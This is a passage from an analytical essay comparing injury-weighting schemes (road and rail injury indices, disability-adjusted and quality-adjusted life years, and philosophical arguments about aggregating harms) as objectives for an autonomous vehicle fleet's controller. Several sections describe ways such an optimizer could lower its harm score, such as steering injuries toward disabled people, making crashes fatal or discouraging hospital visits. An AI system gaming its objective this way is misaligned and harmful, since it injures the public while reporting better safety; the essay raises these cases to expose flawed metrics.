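Although the fractions measure lost health, agencies apply them by AIS grade. The motorcyclist's arm therefore gets a weight of 0.105 and the passenger's spleen 0.593. The ruptured eye would get 0.047 if it were the person's worst injury, so under the Department's table, 12 such eyes would count as slightly less harm than one shattered spleen. The average for grade 5 is high because the grade also includes severe injuries to the brain and spinal cord. That average may be right for a typical mix of grade 5 injuries, but it is far too high for someone who can recover after losing a spleen.

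### How railways weight injuries

Railways use fewer categories. The European Union's index treats one serious injury as "statistically equivalent to 0,1 fatalities", according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*. This figure comes from a 2009 European Commission decision on how to judge whether railways meet their safety targets. The weight is a convention for adding up accidents and does not imply that a particular serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death.

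British railways have a more detailed index, *fatalities and weighted injuries*. RSSB's *GB mainline railway* sets out the old and new versions. (RSSB is the industry's safety and standards body.) In the old one, a death equalled 10 major injuries, 200 of the more serious minor injuries or 1,000 of the rest. In the new one, it equals:

- 8 "specified" injuries, a list that includes most broken bones, amputations, permanent blinding and loss of consciousness from a head injury
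- 40 injuries that send a passenger or member of the public from the site to hospital
- 100 injuries that keep a worker off normal duties for more than seven days
- 1,000 other physical injuries.

RSSB's 2007–08 project, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries (T440)*, aimed to give such weights a "clear robust justification". RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) says the industry changed the categories and weights in January 2021 mainly to match current injury-reporting regulations.

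This made a surprising difference to how passengers' injuries are weighted. The old "major" category covered listed injuries to anyone, with a weight of 0.1, but the definition of a "specified" injury covers only people at work. A worker's lost finger therefore counts as 0.125 of a death, while a passenger's lost leg, if the passenger goes to hospital, apparently counts as 0.025. A low average weight makes sense for the hospital category, since many passengers go to hospital with slight injuries, but it makes much less sense for a passenger who lost a leg.

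The hospital category also makes it easy for a company to improve its score by discouraging people from going to hospital. A passenger with a sore neck counts as 0.025 of a death if an ambulance takes them away and 0.001 if they go home. If the fleet used these weights, the 500 extra minor injuries under policy C would add 12.5 to its score if everyone went to hospital by ambulance, but only 0.5 if they all went home, against the 3 deaths the policy averts.

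### The official weights applied to the fleet

The results below show what happens if the company uses each official weight for a disabling injury and keeps 0.005 for a minor one. They omit Policy C because Policy B does better at all of these weights.

| Source of the weight | Weight | Current | A | B | A scores better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rail, passenger sent to hospital | 0.025 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 10.9 | both |
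| US, grade 2 | 0.047 | 13.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | both |
| EU rail, serious injury | 0.1 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 | current only |
| US, grade 3 | 0.105 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 13.7 | current only |
| British rail, specified injury | 0.125 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 14.5 | neither |
| US, grade 4 | 0.266 | 22.6 | 29.9 | 19.5 | neither |
| US, grade 5 | 0.593 | 35.7 | 59.4 | 31.3 | neither |

The controller chooses B under every weight meant for serious injuries, as long as B is available. But if the company were only deciding whether to replace the current policy with A, it would adopt A under the EU weight and narrowly reject it under the current British weight for workers. Britain's old weight for a major injury was also 0.1, so its change from counting ten injuries as equal to one death to counting eight would have reversed the decision.

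If A's extra victims mostly had ruptured eyes, a company that followed the American table would use the grade 2 weight. The controller would then choose A, and the company could point out that its weights came from the government.

Official weights for serious injuries are probably too low for disabling ones, because the category also includes injuries that heal. Suppose that a third of serious injuries leave a lasting disability, and that the others deserve a weight of 0.02. If the average is 0.1, the disabling ones must have a weight of 0.26, since

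$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.26 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.02 = 0.1$$

These proportions are invented, but any mixture of this kind has the same effect. The average works for a railway comparing last year's safety with the year before, because the mix of injuries probably won't change much. It doesn't work for policy A, which adds only disabling injuries.

Minor injuries have the same problem. Palmer and colleagues cite Swedish insurance data in which minor neck injuries had only a 3% chance of causing lasting loss of function, yet accounted for most of the people still impaired three years later. These injuries score 1 on the AIS, and the FCI predicts no lasting loss from them. If all 500 of the extra minor injuries under policy C were of this kind, about 15 people would have lasting problems. With a weight of 0.005 for every minor injury, C scores 0.5 better than the current policy. With a weight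 of 0.1 for those 15 people's injuries instead, C scores about 0.9 worse. Some of the 15 may have fairly mild symptoms, for which 0.1 is too high, but any weight above about 0.04 makes C the worse policy.

### A steering system with graded injuries

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) was an early attempt to use graded injuries in a vehicle's decisions. The simulated car can't stop in time and must either hit a rigid barrier, with up to two people on board, or steer into up to four pedestrians.

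The car predicts how far its front would crumple against the barrier and how fast it would hit the pedestrians. It converts both predictions to a severity level $n$ between 1 and 5, where the cost per person is

$$(n!)^2$$

Here $n!$ means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, so the five weights are 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. If a prediction falls between two levels, the car interpolates linearly between their weights. It then multiplies the result by the number of people and takes the path with the lower total.

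Pickering and Burnham chose such a steep function so that the car would avoid the most severe crashes. They did not derive it from data on how bad the injuries are. Level 4 has only 0.04 times the weight of level 5, so 25 people at level 4 count the same as one at level 5. These levels don't match disabling injury and death exactly, since even level 3 is approaching the point where a crash could kill. But if the fleet's harm measure used 0.04 as its weight for disabling injuries, the controller would choose policy A.

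One of their examples has two occupants, two pedestrians and an initial speed of 20 metres per second. After braking, the car would hit either target at 17.32 metres per second. For the pedestrians, this is about 37% of the way from level 3 to level 4:

$$2 \times (0.6255 \times 36 + 0.3745 \times 576) \approx 476$$

Pickering and Burnham give a cost of 390 for the two occupants, so the car hits the barrier. But that figure doesn't follow from their own method. The front of the car would crumple by 0.687 metres, which is about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4, so the cost should be

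$$2 \times (0.2946 \times 36 + 0.7054 \times 576) \approx 834$$

Swapping the two proportions gives exactly the published 390, so this looks like a simple slip. With the correct figure, the car would steer into the two pedestrians to spare its two occupants. It would do the same with three pedestrians, for a total of 715. Because level 4 is weighted 16 times as heavily as level 3, almost the whole total depends on the level 4 proportion, one of the two that appear to have been swapped.

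## Disability-adjusted life years as a harm measure

An injury's grade doesn't show what condition it will leave someone in, or for how long. Health economists try to measure both by giving each condition a *disability weight*, from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death), and multiplying it by the time people spend in that condition. They then add the years of life lost to early death. The total is in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life.

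Most of these figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which has estimated the toll of diseases and injuries around the world for more than 30 years. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), which reports the study's results for 2023, the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs that year. The study adds *years of life lost* (YLL), which measure early death, to *years lived with disability* (YLD):

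$$\text{YLL} = \sum_a D_a L_a \qquad \text{YLD} = \sum_c P_c\, w_c \qquad \text{DALY} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}$$

Here $D_a$ is the number of people who die at age $a$, and $L_a$ is how many more years someone of that age could expect to live. $P_c$ is the number of people living with condition $c$ during the year, and $w_c$ is its disability weight.

A fleet planner needs to know how much harm a crash will do over the victim's whole life. If a death counts as $L$ lost years, an injury with weight $w$ that lasts for the same $L$ years counts as $wL$, so $1/w$ such injuries still equal one death. This holds only if the victims are the same age and the injury doesn't shorten their lives. An injury that shortens life by $S$ years counts as $S + w(L - S)$, so fewer of them equal a death.

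### How surveys produce the weights

The first large set of weights, published in 1996, came from a panel of ten health experts. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* notes that critics objected to relying on so few people. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues instead surveyed 13,902 members of the general public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people through a website (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012).

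Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different condition, and chose the healthier one. The descriptions avoided medical terms. In the household surveys, each description had at most 35 words, and each respondent judged 15 pairs.

The researchers could then work out how far apart two conditions are from how often people agreed about them. Almost everyone will say that losing a toe is less serious than going blind, but people will disagree about two conditions of similar severity. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the severities of two conditions, the model is

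$$P(i \text{ judged healthier than } j) = \Phi(s_j - s_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are equally severe. If 84% choose the person with condition $i$, then condition $j$ is one unit more severe.

These comparisons rank the conditions and show the distances between them, but they don't show how any condition compares with death. For that, the researchers asked some of the web respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives and programmes that prevent disease. Someone who thinks that preventing 5,000 cases of a condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths in effect gives the condition a weight of 0.2. The researchers asked these questions about only 30 conditions. They fitted a line relating the severities of those conditions to their weights, on a transformed scale that keeps every weight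 between 0 and 1, and used it to calculate the weights of the other conditions.

### Agreement about illness, not about death

The paired comparisons gave similar results in very different places. The correlation between each survey and the pooled results was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 even between the highly educated web respondents and the Tanzanian respondents, who had the least schooling.

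*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most weights changed little for conditions whose descriptions stayed the same. Of the respondents who saw the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer both times. Individual answers were therefore fairly noisy, but this matters less in a sample of about 60,000.

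Some disability weights still differ greatly between countries. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a moderate acute infection has a weight of 0.424, compared with 0.051 in the GBD. The comparison with death is a bigger problem for an optimizer. The household surveys included no questions about that comparison, so they can't show whether people in different countries would accept the same number of injuries to prevent a death.

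The later surveys didn't settle the comparison with death either. The European survey asked people to compare life-saving programmes with other programmes, but many seem to have answered at random, so Salomon and colleagues reused the answers from the 2010 web survey. The Japanese researchers did the same after their own respondents failed to distinguish between conditions. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* used the GBD's 2013 weights as its anchor, so its comparison with death comes from the same answers.

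A small number of answers to one web survey therefore determine how many injuries equal a death in all of these studies. The respondents were volunteers, of whom 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. The surveys could agree perfectly about which conditions are worse even if these answers put every weight at half its proper value.

### One leg, two verdicts

The GBD's 2021 edition took its weights from the same surveys, according to *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, and the 2023 edition closely followed its methods. The weights that Salomon and colleagues published in 2015 are therefore probably close to the current ones, at least for most injuries. The list has grown since then. They covered 235 conditions, while IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* has 440,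 including combinations. (IHME is the institute in Seattle that coordinates the study.)

Now suppose that every death or disabling injury in the fleet happens to someone who would otherwise have lived in good health for another 40 years. The 6 deaths that policy A averts each year then save 240 years of life. The last column below shows how many years its 50 extra disabling injuries would cost if they were all of one kind:

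| Lifelong condition | Weight (95% uncertainty interval) | Injuries equal to one death | Years lost from 50 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg amputated, treated | 0.039 (0.023–0.059) | 26 | 78 |
| One leg amputated, untreated | 0.173 (0.118–0.240) | 5.8 | 346 |
| Blindness | 0.187 (0.124–0.260) | 5.3 | 374 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.296 (0.198–0.414) | 3.4 | 592 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, untreated | 0.623 (0.434–0.777) | 1.6 | 1,246 |
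| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.589 (0.415–0.748) | 1.7 | 1,178 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, untreated | 0.732 (0.544–0.871) | 1.4 | 1,464 |

Policy A beats the current policy only if the 50 injuries add up to less than 240 years. It does so if the victims lose a leg and get treatment, but not if they lose a leg and go untreated, or suffer any other injury in the table. Policy B doesn't change this. If a minor injury counts as 0.005 of a death, as before, A has the best score of all four policies at a weight of 0.039, and B has the best score at 0.173.

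The approval of A doesn't depend on the exact weight for a treated amputation. Tripling the weight from 0.039 to 0.117 would still leave A slightly ahead of the current policy, though doubling it would put B ahead of A. The 0.039 weight implies that cutting off 26 people's legs is no worse than killing one person, which many people would find hard to believe. It is also far below the weight of about 0.1 that transport agencies use for a typical serious injury.

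The 2023 results give some reason for caution about the spinal weights. *Evolving Global Burden of GBD-Defined Spinal Cord Lesions, 2014–2023* (Fani, Gregorczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.54 million people living with spinal cord lesions and 8.02 million years lived with disability, or about 0.29 per person. Neck injuries account for 63.5% of those years. With the weights in the table, the average would be at least 0.43, even if everyone had treatment. The GBD reduces its figures for people who have several conditions, but this adjustment would have to remove a third of the total to explain the gap. The study may also have changed the weights or counted milder injuries. Policy A would still fail by a wide margin with a weight of 0.29, since 50 such injuries would amount to 580 years lived with disability.

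### How a few words can change the result

The 2012 and 2015 weights differ most where researchers rewrote the descriptions. When they added incontinence to the description of spinal cord injuries, the weight for a treated injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after they added its effects on communication and relationships.

With the older spinal weight, 50 people with paralysed legs would lose only 94 years in total. A controller using the best available weights would therefore have adopted policy A in 2012 and rejected it in 2015, although no one's condition had changed.

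Some of the 2012 weights also ranked injuries in an implausible order. Losing one leg, with treatment, had a weight of 0.021, while losing one or more fingers had a weight of 0.030. Losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of 0.044, while losing one arm, with or without treatment, had a weight of 0.130. The uncertainty intervals for the leg and the fingers overlap, so the weights are not evidence that losing fingers is worse. But an optimizer that uses only the central estimates would prefer the loss of a leg to the loss of fingers. The 2015 weights corrected both cases.

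Few people live with a double arm amputation, so these errors have little effect on a study of global health, but an optimizer would select for them. Even for common injuries, different methods can produce very different weights. In the studies covered by *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014), the weight for paraplegia ranges from 0.047 to 0.725, so one death could equal anything from 21 cases to fewer than two.

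### Other ways to lower the score

The GBD assigns all of a dead person's lost years to the year of death, but counts an injured person's years of disability as they happen. This suits a study that describes each year's health, but would work badly as an annual score for the fleet. Suppose policy A's 50 extra injuries are all treated spinal injuries below the neck. In the first year, the company would gain 240 years for the 6 deaths it averted and lose only about 15 for the injuries. The annual loss would grow by another 15 each year as more people were injured, so A would have the better annual score for 16 years. The company can avoid this by counting all the disability an injury is expected to cause over a lifetime in the year the injury occurs.

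If all the additional victims lose a leg, policy A scores better than the current policy once about 40% of them are treated, and better than policy B once about three quarters are. The company could help the victims by paying for their treatment, but it would get the same lower disability weight if a hospital or the victims paid, because DALYs don't include the cost of care. A controller could also improve its score by moving dangerous traffic to districts with better rehabilitation clinics.

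**People with several conditions.** Adding weights together could give someone with many conditions a total above 1, so the GBD combines them by multiplication. For two conditions, the usual formula is

$$w = 1 - (1 - w_1)(1 - w_2)$$

Combining disability weights multiplicatively makes a new injury count for less if the victim is already disabled. Blindness normally has a weight of 0.187, but it adds only 0.077 for someone with a treated spinal injury at the neck. One death equals about 5 new cases of blindness among otherwise healthy people, but 13 among people with that spinal injury. An optimizer could lower its harm score by directing injuries towards disabled people.

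The formula also assumes that the effects of two injuries are separate, which isn't true of eyes. Losing sight in one eye has a weight of 0.017. Applying the formula to both eyes gives 0.034, less than a fifth of the weight for blindness. The GBD avoids this mistake by listing blindness as its own condition, but software that looked up each eye separately could easily make it.

A death counts as more lost years if the victim is young. Suppose one person has 60 years left to live and another has 15. Giving the younger person a treated spinal injury below the neck adds 17.8 years to the measure, and killing the older one adds 15, so the controller would kill the older person rather than injure the younger one. Counting every death as the same number of years would remove this effect, but killing a child would then count the same as killing a 95-year-old, which some people would also reject.

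Disability-adjusted life years can understate harm when an injury causes death years later. Someone who lives 40 years with a treated spinal injury at the neck loses 23.6 years to disability. If the injury also makes them die ten years early, they lose 17.7 years to disability and 10 to early death, or 27.7 in total. But if the company doesn't connect the death to the crash, it records only the 17.7, which is less than the 23.6 it would record for the less harmful injury.

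Salomon and colleagues set out to measure lost health rather than lost wellbeing. They point out that the same loss of health can do more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance. Their weights also leave out a parent's grief, a lost career, and the years that a relative spends as an unpaid carer. This focus on health may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in earlier GBD estimates to about 0.20 in their survey.

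DALYs improve on the injury scales by accounting for how long an injury lasts. If each of policy C's 500 extra minor injuries is mild neck pain (weight 0.053) for three months, the injuries add up to under 7 years, compared with the 120 years that C saves by averting 3 deaths. C then scores slightly better than B if the disabling injuries are untreated leg amputations. But if the pain lasts for 40 years in 3% of cases, the share with lasting loss in the Swedish insurance data, B again scores better.

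### Do the weights undervalue disabled people or disability?

One objection is that DALYs treat a disabled person's life as worth less than other people's. If a year with paralysed legs counts as 0.7 of a healthy year, it seems to follow that the person living it matters 70% as much as a healthy person. Critics of the 1996 weights also raised ethical concerns about the *person trade-off*, a survey method in which people compare health outcomes as if they were dividing up resources.

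The usual reply is that a weight describes a person's health, not the person's value. In the GBD, "disability" means any loss of health, including a week of flu. The main survey question is which of two people is healthier, not which has the better life or which a doctor should save. Keeping the weights above zero also has a practical purpose, because a measure that gave paralysis a weight of 0 would provide no reason to prevent it.

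This is a good defence of the GBD as a description of the world's health, but it works less well when someone uses DALYs to decide whom to save. The effect on disabled people then depends on the arithmetic, whatever the researchers meant the weights to measure.

Another objection is that the public doesn't know what a disability is like. People often adapt to a lasting condition, and someone who has never had it may imagine only the loss. But someone who has adapted may rate the condition as mild even though it still stops them from walking. Salomon and colleagues give this as a reason patients' answers could understate a loss of health. They also report the argument that in a democracy, the public's views should count in public policy decisions.

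Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, built disability weights from 29,770 injured people's reports of their own health. *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on patient-reported data* does the same for children and adolescents. It gives a weight of 0.125 a year after a moderate or severe brain injury, lower than the public's weights for the lasting effects of such injuries (0.231 for moderate, 0.637 for severe). But its weight for bruises and open wounds is 0.071, much higher than the public's weight of 0.006 for an open wound.

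The categories don't match exactly, and children may recover unusually well, so some of these differences may have nothing to do with who answered. Still, in this comparison patients' reports make brain injuries count for less and small wounds for much more, rather than making every injury look milder. A company that switched from one set of weights to the other would change its controller's priorities, and neither set is obviously right.

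Others object that the weights are too low. Short descriptions leave out pain and dependence on other people, as the changes to the spinal weights suggest. Measuring health alone also leaves out much of what makes an injury bad. The best reply is that researchers can test and improve the descriptions, as they did in 2015, but that helps only with omissions that someone has noticed. The scale also stops at 1, so it can't represent a condition that a patient considers worse than death.

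### Causing a disability and saving a disabled person

Raising the low weights would increase the measured harm of giving someone a condition, but it would also change the measured benefit of saving someone who already has it, because a DALY calculation uses the same weight for both.

Suppose someone could live another $L$ years. Giving them a condition with weight $w$ costs $wL$. If they already have the condition, saving their life prevents $L$ years of early death but adds $wL$ years lived with disability, so the net benefit is only $(1 - w)L$. These two amounts always add up to the same total:

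$$wL + (1 - w)L = L$$

So any increase in the harm of causing a disability reduces the benefit of saving a disabled person by the same amount. Here are three weights when $L$ is 40 years:

| Weight | Harm of causing the condition | Benefit of saving someone who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.039 (treated leg amputation) | 1.6 years | 38.4 years |
| 0.296 (treated spinal injury below the neck) | 11.8 years | 28.2 years |
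| 0.6 (a higher weight for the same spinal injury) | 24 years | 16 years |

A low disability weight gives the controller only a small penalty for disabling people, but a high one gives it less reason to avoid killing someone who is already disabled. If a vehicle had to hit either a pedestrian who could walk or a wheelchair user of the same age, a weight of 0.296 would lead it to hit the wheelchair user, because that death would count as 28.2 lost years instead of 40. Raising the weight to protect people from paralysis would make this bias worse.

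The company could instead count every death at the full $L$ years, regardless of the victim's health, and apply a separate weight, $c$, only to disabilities that the fleet causes. The GBD's formula for years of life lost already gives everyone who dies at the same age the same number of years. The bias appears only when a planner also counts the years of disability that a death prevents, so the company would leave those out.

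This solves the problem for people who are already disabled. The wheelchair user's death now counts as 40 years lost, the same as the other pedestrian's. The company can also set $c$ at 0.6 for paralysis without making any disabled person's life count for less. The 50 injuries under policy A then count as 1,200 years lost, against the 240 years the policy saves. The company has to justify its choice of $c$, though, because the number no longer comes from the GBD's surveys.

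Using separate weights can also count the same loss twice. With a single weight, paralysing someone and then killing them shortly afterwards adds about 40 years to the harm score, the same as killing them immediately. With separate weights and $c$ at 0.6, a victim who is paralysed in a crash and dies in hospital a week later adds 24 years for the paralysis and 40 for the death, a total of 64, while one who dies at the scene adds only 40. A controller could therefore lower its score by making sure that such victims die immediately. To prevent this, the company would have to count only the final outcome of each crash.

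A harder case is someone who can survive only with a new disability. Suppose two people are trapped after a crash and rescuers can reach only one in time. The first would recover fully, and the second would survive with paralysed legs. Saving the first prevents a loss of 40 years. Saving the second also prevents a death, but the benefit is only 16 years if the paralysis counts as a new injury. The higher the company sets $c$ to discourage paralysing people, the less it values saving the second person.

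The company could give full credit for the second rescue by not counting injuries that nobody could have prevented. But someone would then have to decide which injuries those were, and the company would have an incentive to claim that its victims would otherwise have died.

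## Whether death ranks worst and whether lesser harms can outweigh it

A DALY measure can't treat any injury as worse than death, because its weights stop at 1, the weight for death. It also adds harms up across people, so enough sore necks will count for more than a death. The weights that transport agencies use share both features. Many people find at least one hard to accept, and a designer who rejects either needs a different kind of measure.

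### How a life gets a score below zero

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can rank a very bad state of health below death. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in a very bad state can count as less than 0. In Britain the values come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each, giving 3,125 possible health states.

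Researchers find the values by asking members of the public to trade length of life against health. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* sets out the usual method. An interviewer describes ten years in a health state and finds the number of healthy years the respondent considers equally good. Someone who chooses four healthy years gives the state a value of 4/10, or 0.4.

This doesn't work if the respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years, so that the respondent has something to give up. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives the example of someone who thinks five healthy years are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. If $v$ is the value of that state, then

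$$5 = 10 + 10v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = -0.5$$

The lowest possible value is −1, for a respondent who would rather die now than live through all twenty years. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* points out that this person might have gone lower if the interviewer had offered more healthy years to trade. So the bottom of the scale depends partly on how researchers design the interview. Other respondents never go below 0, even for the worst state, perhaps because they don't believe any state is worse than death.

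*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), based on 1,200 interviews, values the worst state (extreme problems of all five kinds) at −0.567, on a scale where 0 is death. That is close to the −0.594 from the older three-level questionnaire. But *Valuing health-related quality of life*, an earlier study of the English public, put the worst state at −0.285 and only 5.1% of states below 0, compared with over a third for the three-level questionnaire. That share varies even more between countries, from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore, according to Schneider.

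NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by ABPI, which represents drug companies. In *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran 39 past NICE decisions with the new values, which barely moved the bottom of the scale but moved most bad states closer to full health. The measured benefit of cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, rose by an average of 12.5%, while that of treatments that improve health without extending life fell by 37.5%. If the fleet scored its crashes in QALYs, the same switch would make most injuries count for less against deaths.

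### When a killing improves the score

Schneider illustrates what negative values would mean with a patient called Alice, whose health state has a value of −0.1. A new treatment would give her ten more years in that state at no extra cost. Those years count as a loss of one QALY, so by this calculation she should not receive the treatment, even if she enjoys her life.

An average can hide the same effect. Two other patients with Alice's disease have values of 0.2 and 0.4, and a life-extending treatment for them costs £12,667 per QALY. Adding Alice to the group lowers the average value and raises the cost to £22,754 per QALY. If the limit is £20,000, all three patients lose the treatment.

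A fleet controller could go beyond withholding treatment and cause deaths to improve its score. Suppose a crash victim would otherwise have lived in good health for 40 years. Leaving that person in the worst EQ-5D state for 40 years loses 1.567 × 40, or about 63 QALYs, while killing them loses only 40. The controller could therefore improve its score by about 23 QALYs by making the crash violent enough to kill the victim. It could also improve its score by killing people whose health was already valued below 0. Schneider estimates that the older British values put about 840,000 adults in England in that group.

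Capping the weight of an injury at 1 prevents this, but then survival never counts as worse than death. Suppose the controller can turn a fatal crash into one that leaves the victim in constant agony for 40 years. If the agony has a weight of 0.95, it counts as 38 lost years and the death as 40, so the controller chooses the agony.

### What people in these states report

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, and may be able to communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to complete a questionnaire. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 gave enough answers for the analysis. Patients rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the illness. The researchers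 counted the 47 patients (72%) who scored 0 or above as happy. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

The 72% probably overstates how happy these patients are as a group. The 47 happy patients were only 28% of those invited, and patients who skipped the quality-of-life questions had more pain than those who answered them. Patients also needed helpers to pass on their answers. 58% didn't want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and even among the happy patients, only half wanted to be revived.

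Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, but unhappy patients may also die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a six-year follow-up of 39 patients in which nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, but the same doubt applies to that result.

Still, outsiders seem to imagine that being locked in is much worse. In *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* (Demertzi, Jox and colleagues, 2014), 59% of respondents thought this was worse for the patient than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state.

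Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, tested the older British values more directly by surveying 10,000 Swedes aged 65 and over. About two thirds responded, and 115 of them were in states valued below 0 on that scale. Roughly 45% of the 115 described themselves as happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. Schneider reports that when about 45,000 people in Sweden valued their own health, even the worst state had a value of 0.34.

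None of this shows that every life is worth living to the person who has it, and the figures leave out people too ill to answer a survey. But it is good evidence against letting the public's average decide that a particular stranger would be better off dead. The public also wasn't asked that question. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the interviews ask people about their own health, not about how to divide resources among others.

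Schneider proposes that extra life should never count as less than zero, while patients stay free to refuse treatment. For the fleet, this means capping an injury's weight at 1, the weight of a death. The cap seems safer because a controller can't ask pedestrians what they would prefer, and many survivors can still decide for themselves. It is hardest on survivors who can't communicate, or who want help dying where the law forbids it.

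The cap doesn't weaken the case against policy A, which scores worse than the current policy at any weight above about 0.12. The cap matters only when comparing a death with one survivor's terrible injury, as in the legal dispute over whether blinding a soldier is worse than killing one.

### From a death to a headache in small steps

Adding up lesser harms raises a separate problem. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, sets out an argument with four premises, taken from the philosopher Dale Dorsey:

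- *Badness.* A headache is bad.
- *Aggregation.* Bad things add up across people.
- *Continuity.* For any harm, there is a less severe one that would be worse if enough people suffered it.
- *Transitivity.* If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

The conclusion is that some number of mild headaches is worse than the death of an innocent person.

It seems worse for ten people to have serious migraines six days a week than for one person to have them seven days a week. It seems worse again for a hundred people to have them five days a week, and so on down to a headache that people barely notice. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that continuity alone doesn't guarantee that the chain reaches this mild headache, because the steps could keep shrinking before it gets there. Schönherr avoids the problem by using a chain with a definite end.

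The argument doesn't establish how many headaches outweigh a death. If the chain has 24 steps and each needs ten times as many people as the last, the number is $10^{24}$, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If each step needs only twice as many people, the number is about 17 million. So a company could accept the argument and still find that minor injuries never outweigh a death in practice.

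In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) accepts the conclusion and argues that most people are already committed to something like it. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think the government has to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross doesn't think it matters that nobody can tell which victims would have lived under the lower limit. He argues that a governor who bombs a city to kill a few hidden survivors of a disaster is no better than one who identifies them first.

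Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion in two steps. First, one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them will die. Second, it is better for all five million to run that risk than to have a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million such headaches. The American value of a statistical life is consistent with the second step. At $14.2 million per death, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $14.20, and plenty of people would pay that to avoid a day-long headache.

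A critic could reply that people who accept a small risk to avoid their own headaches all get something in return, while someone who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing. This difference is a reason to doubt the comparison between the shared risk and the single death, even though the shared risk kills more people.

### Where to break the chain

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise. The simplest way to reject continuity is to hold that one death is worse than any number of lesser injuries. Norcross points out that, on this view, it would be better to mutilate every sentient being in the universe than to let one person die.

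Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, also rejects continuity but draws the line in a different place. Dorsey argues that headaches can't outweigh the loss of a good life because they don't interfere with the major projects and relationships that shape it. Many disabling injuries do interfere with those projects and relationships, so on this view they could be on the same side of the line as death, with sore necks on the other.

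Schönherr objects that any such line has to separate two harms that are almost equally bad. Bob, for example, has always wanted to be a trombonist, but the noise gives him such bad headaches that he takes up the flute, his second choice. On Dorsey's view, Bob having to give up the trombone is worse than a million people having terrible migraines for a month, as long as none of them has to give up a major project.

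Larry Temkin objects to transitivity. He imagines a very long life that includes two years of torture, then repeatedly replaces the pain with one slightly milder but twice as long. Each change seems to make the life worse. After 24 changes, the pain is only a sore hangnail, but it lasts more than 32 million years. Temkin judges this still better than the two years of torture. Norcross doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about lives of that length, since two years in 32 million is proportional to 2.6 minutes in eighty years.

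Whether or not Temkin is right, no single score can express this view, because numerical rankings are always transitive. An optimizer that followed it could also face a choice with no best option. In one of Norcross's examples, a trolley driver can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option is better.

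### Harms too small to count against a death

T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm question aggregation instead. Scanlon imagines a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuers can't free him without interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they should free him no matter how many people are watching, because a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person separately, and no viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

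Kamm considers a doctor who can save only one of two dying people. Saving the first would also cure a third person's sore throat, while saving the second would not. Kamm denies that the sore throat should decide who lives, even as a tie-breaker.

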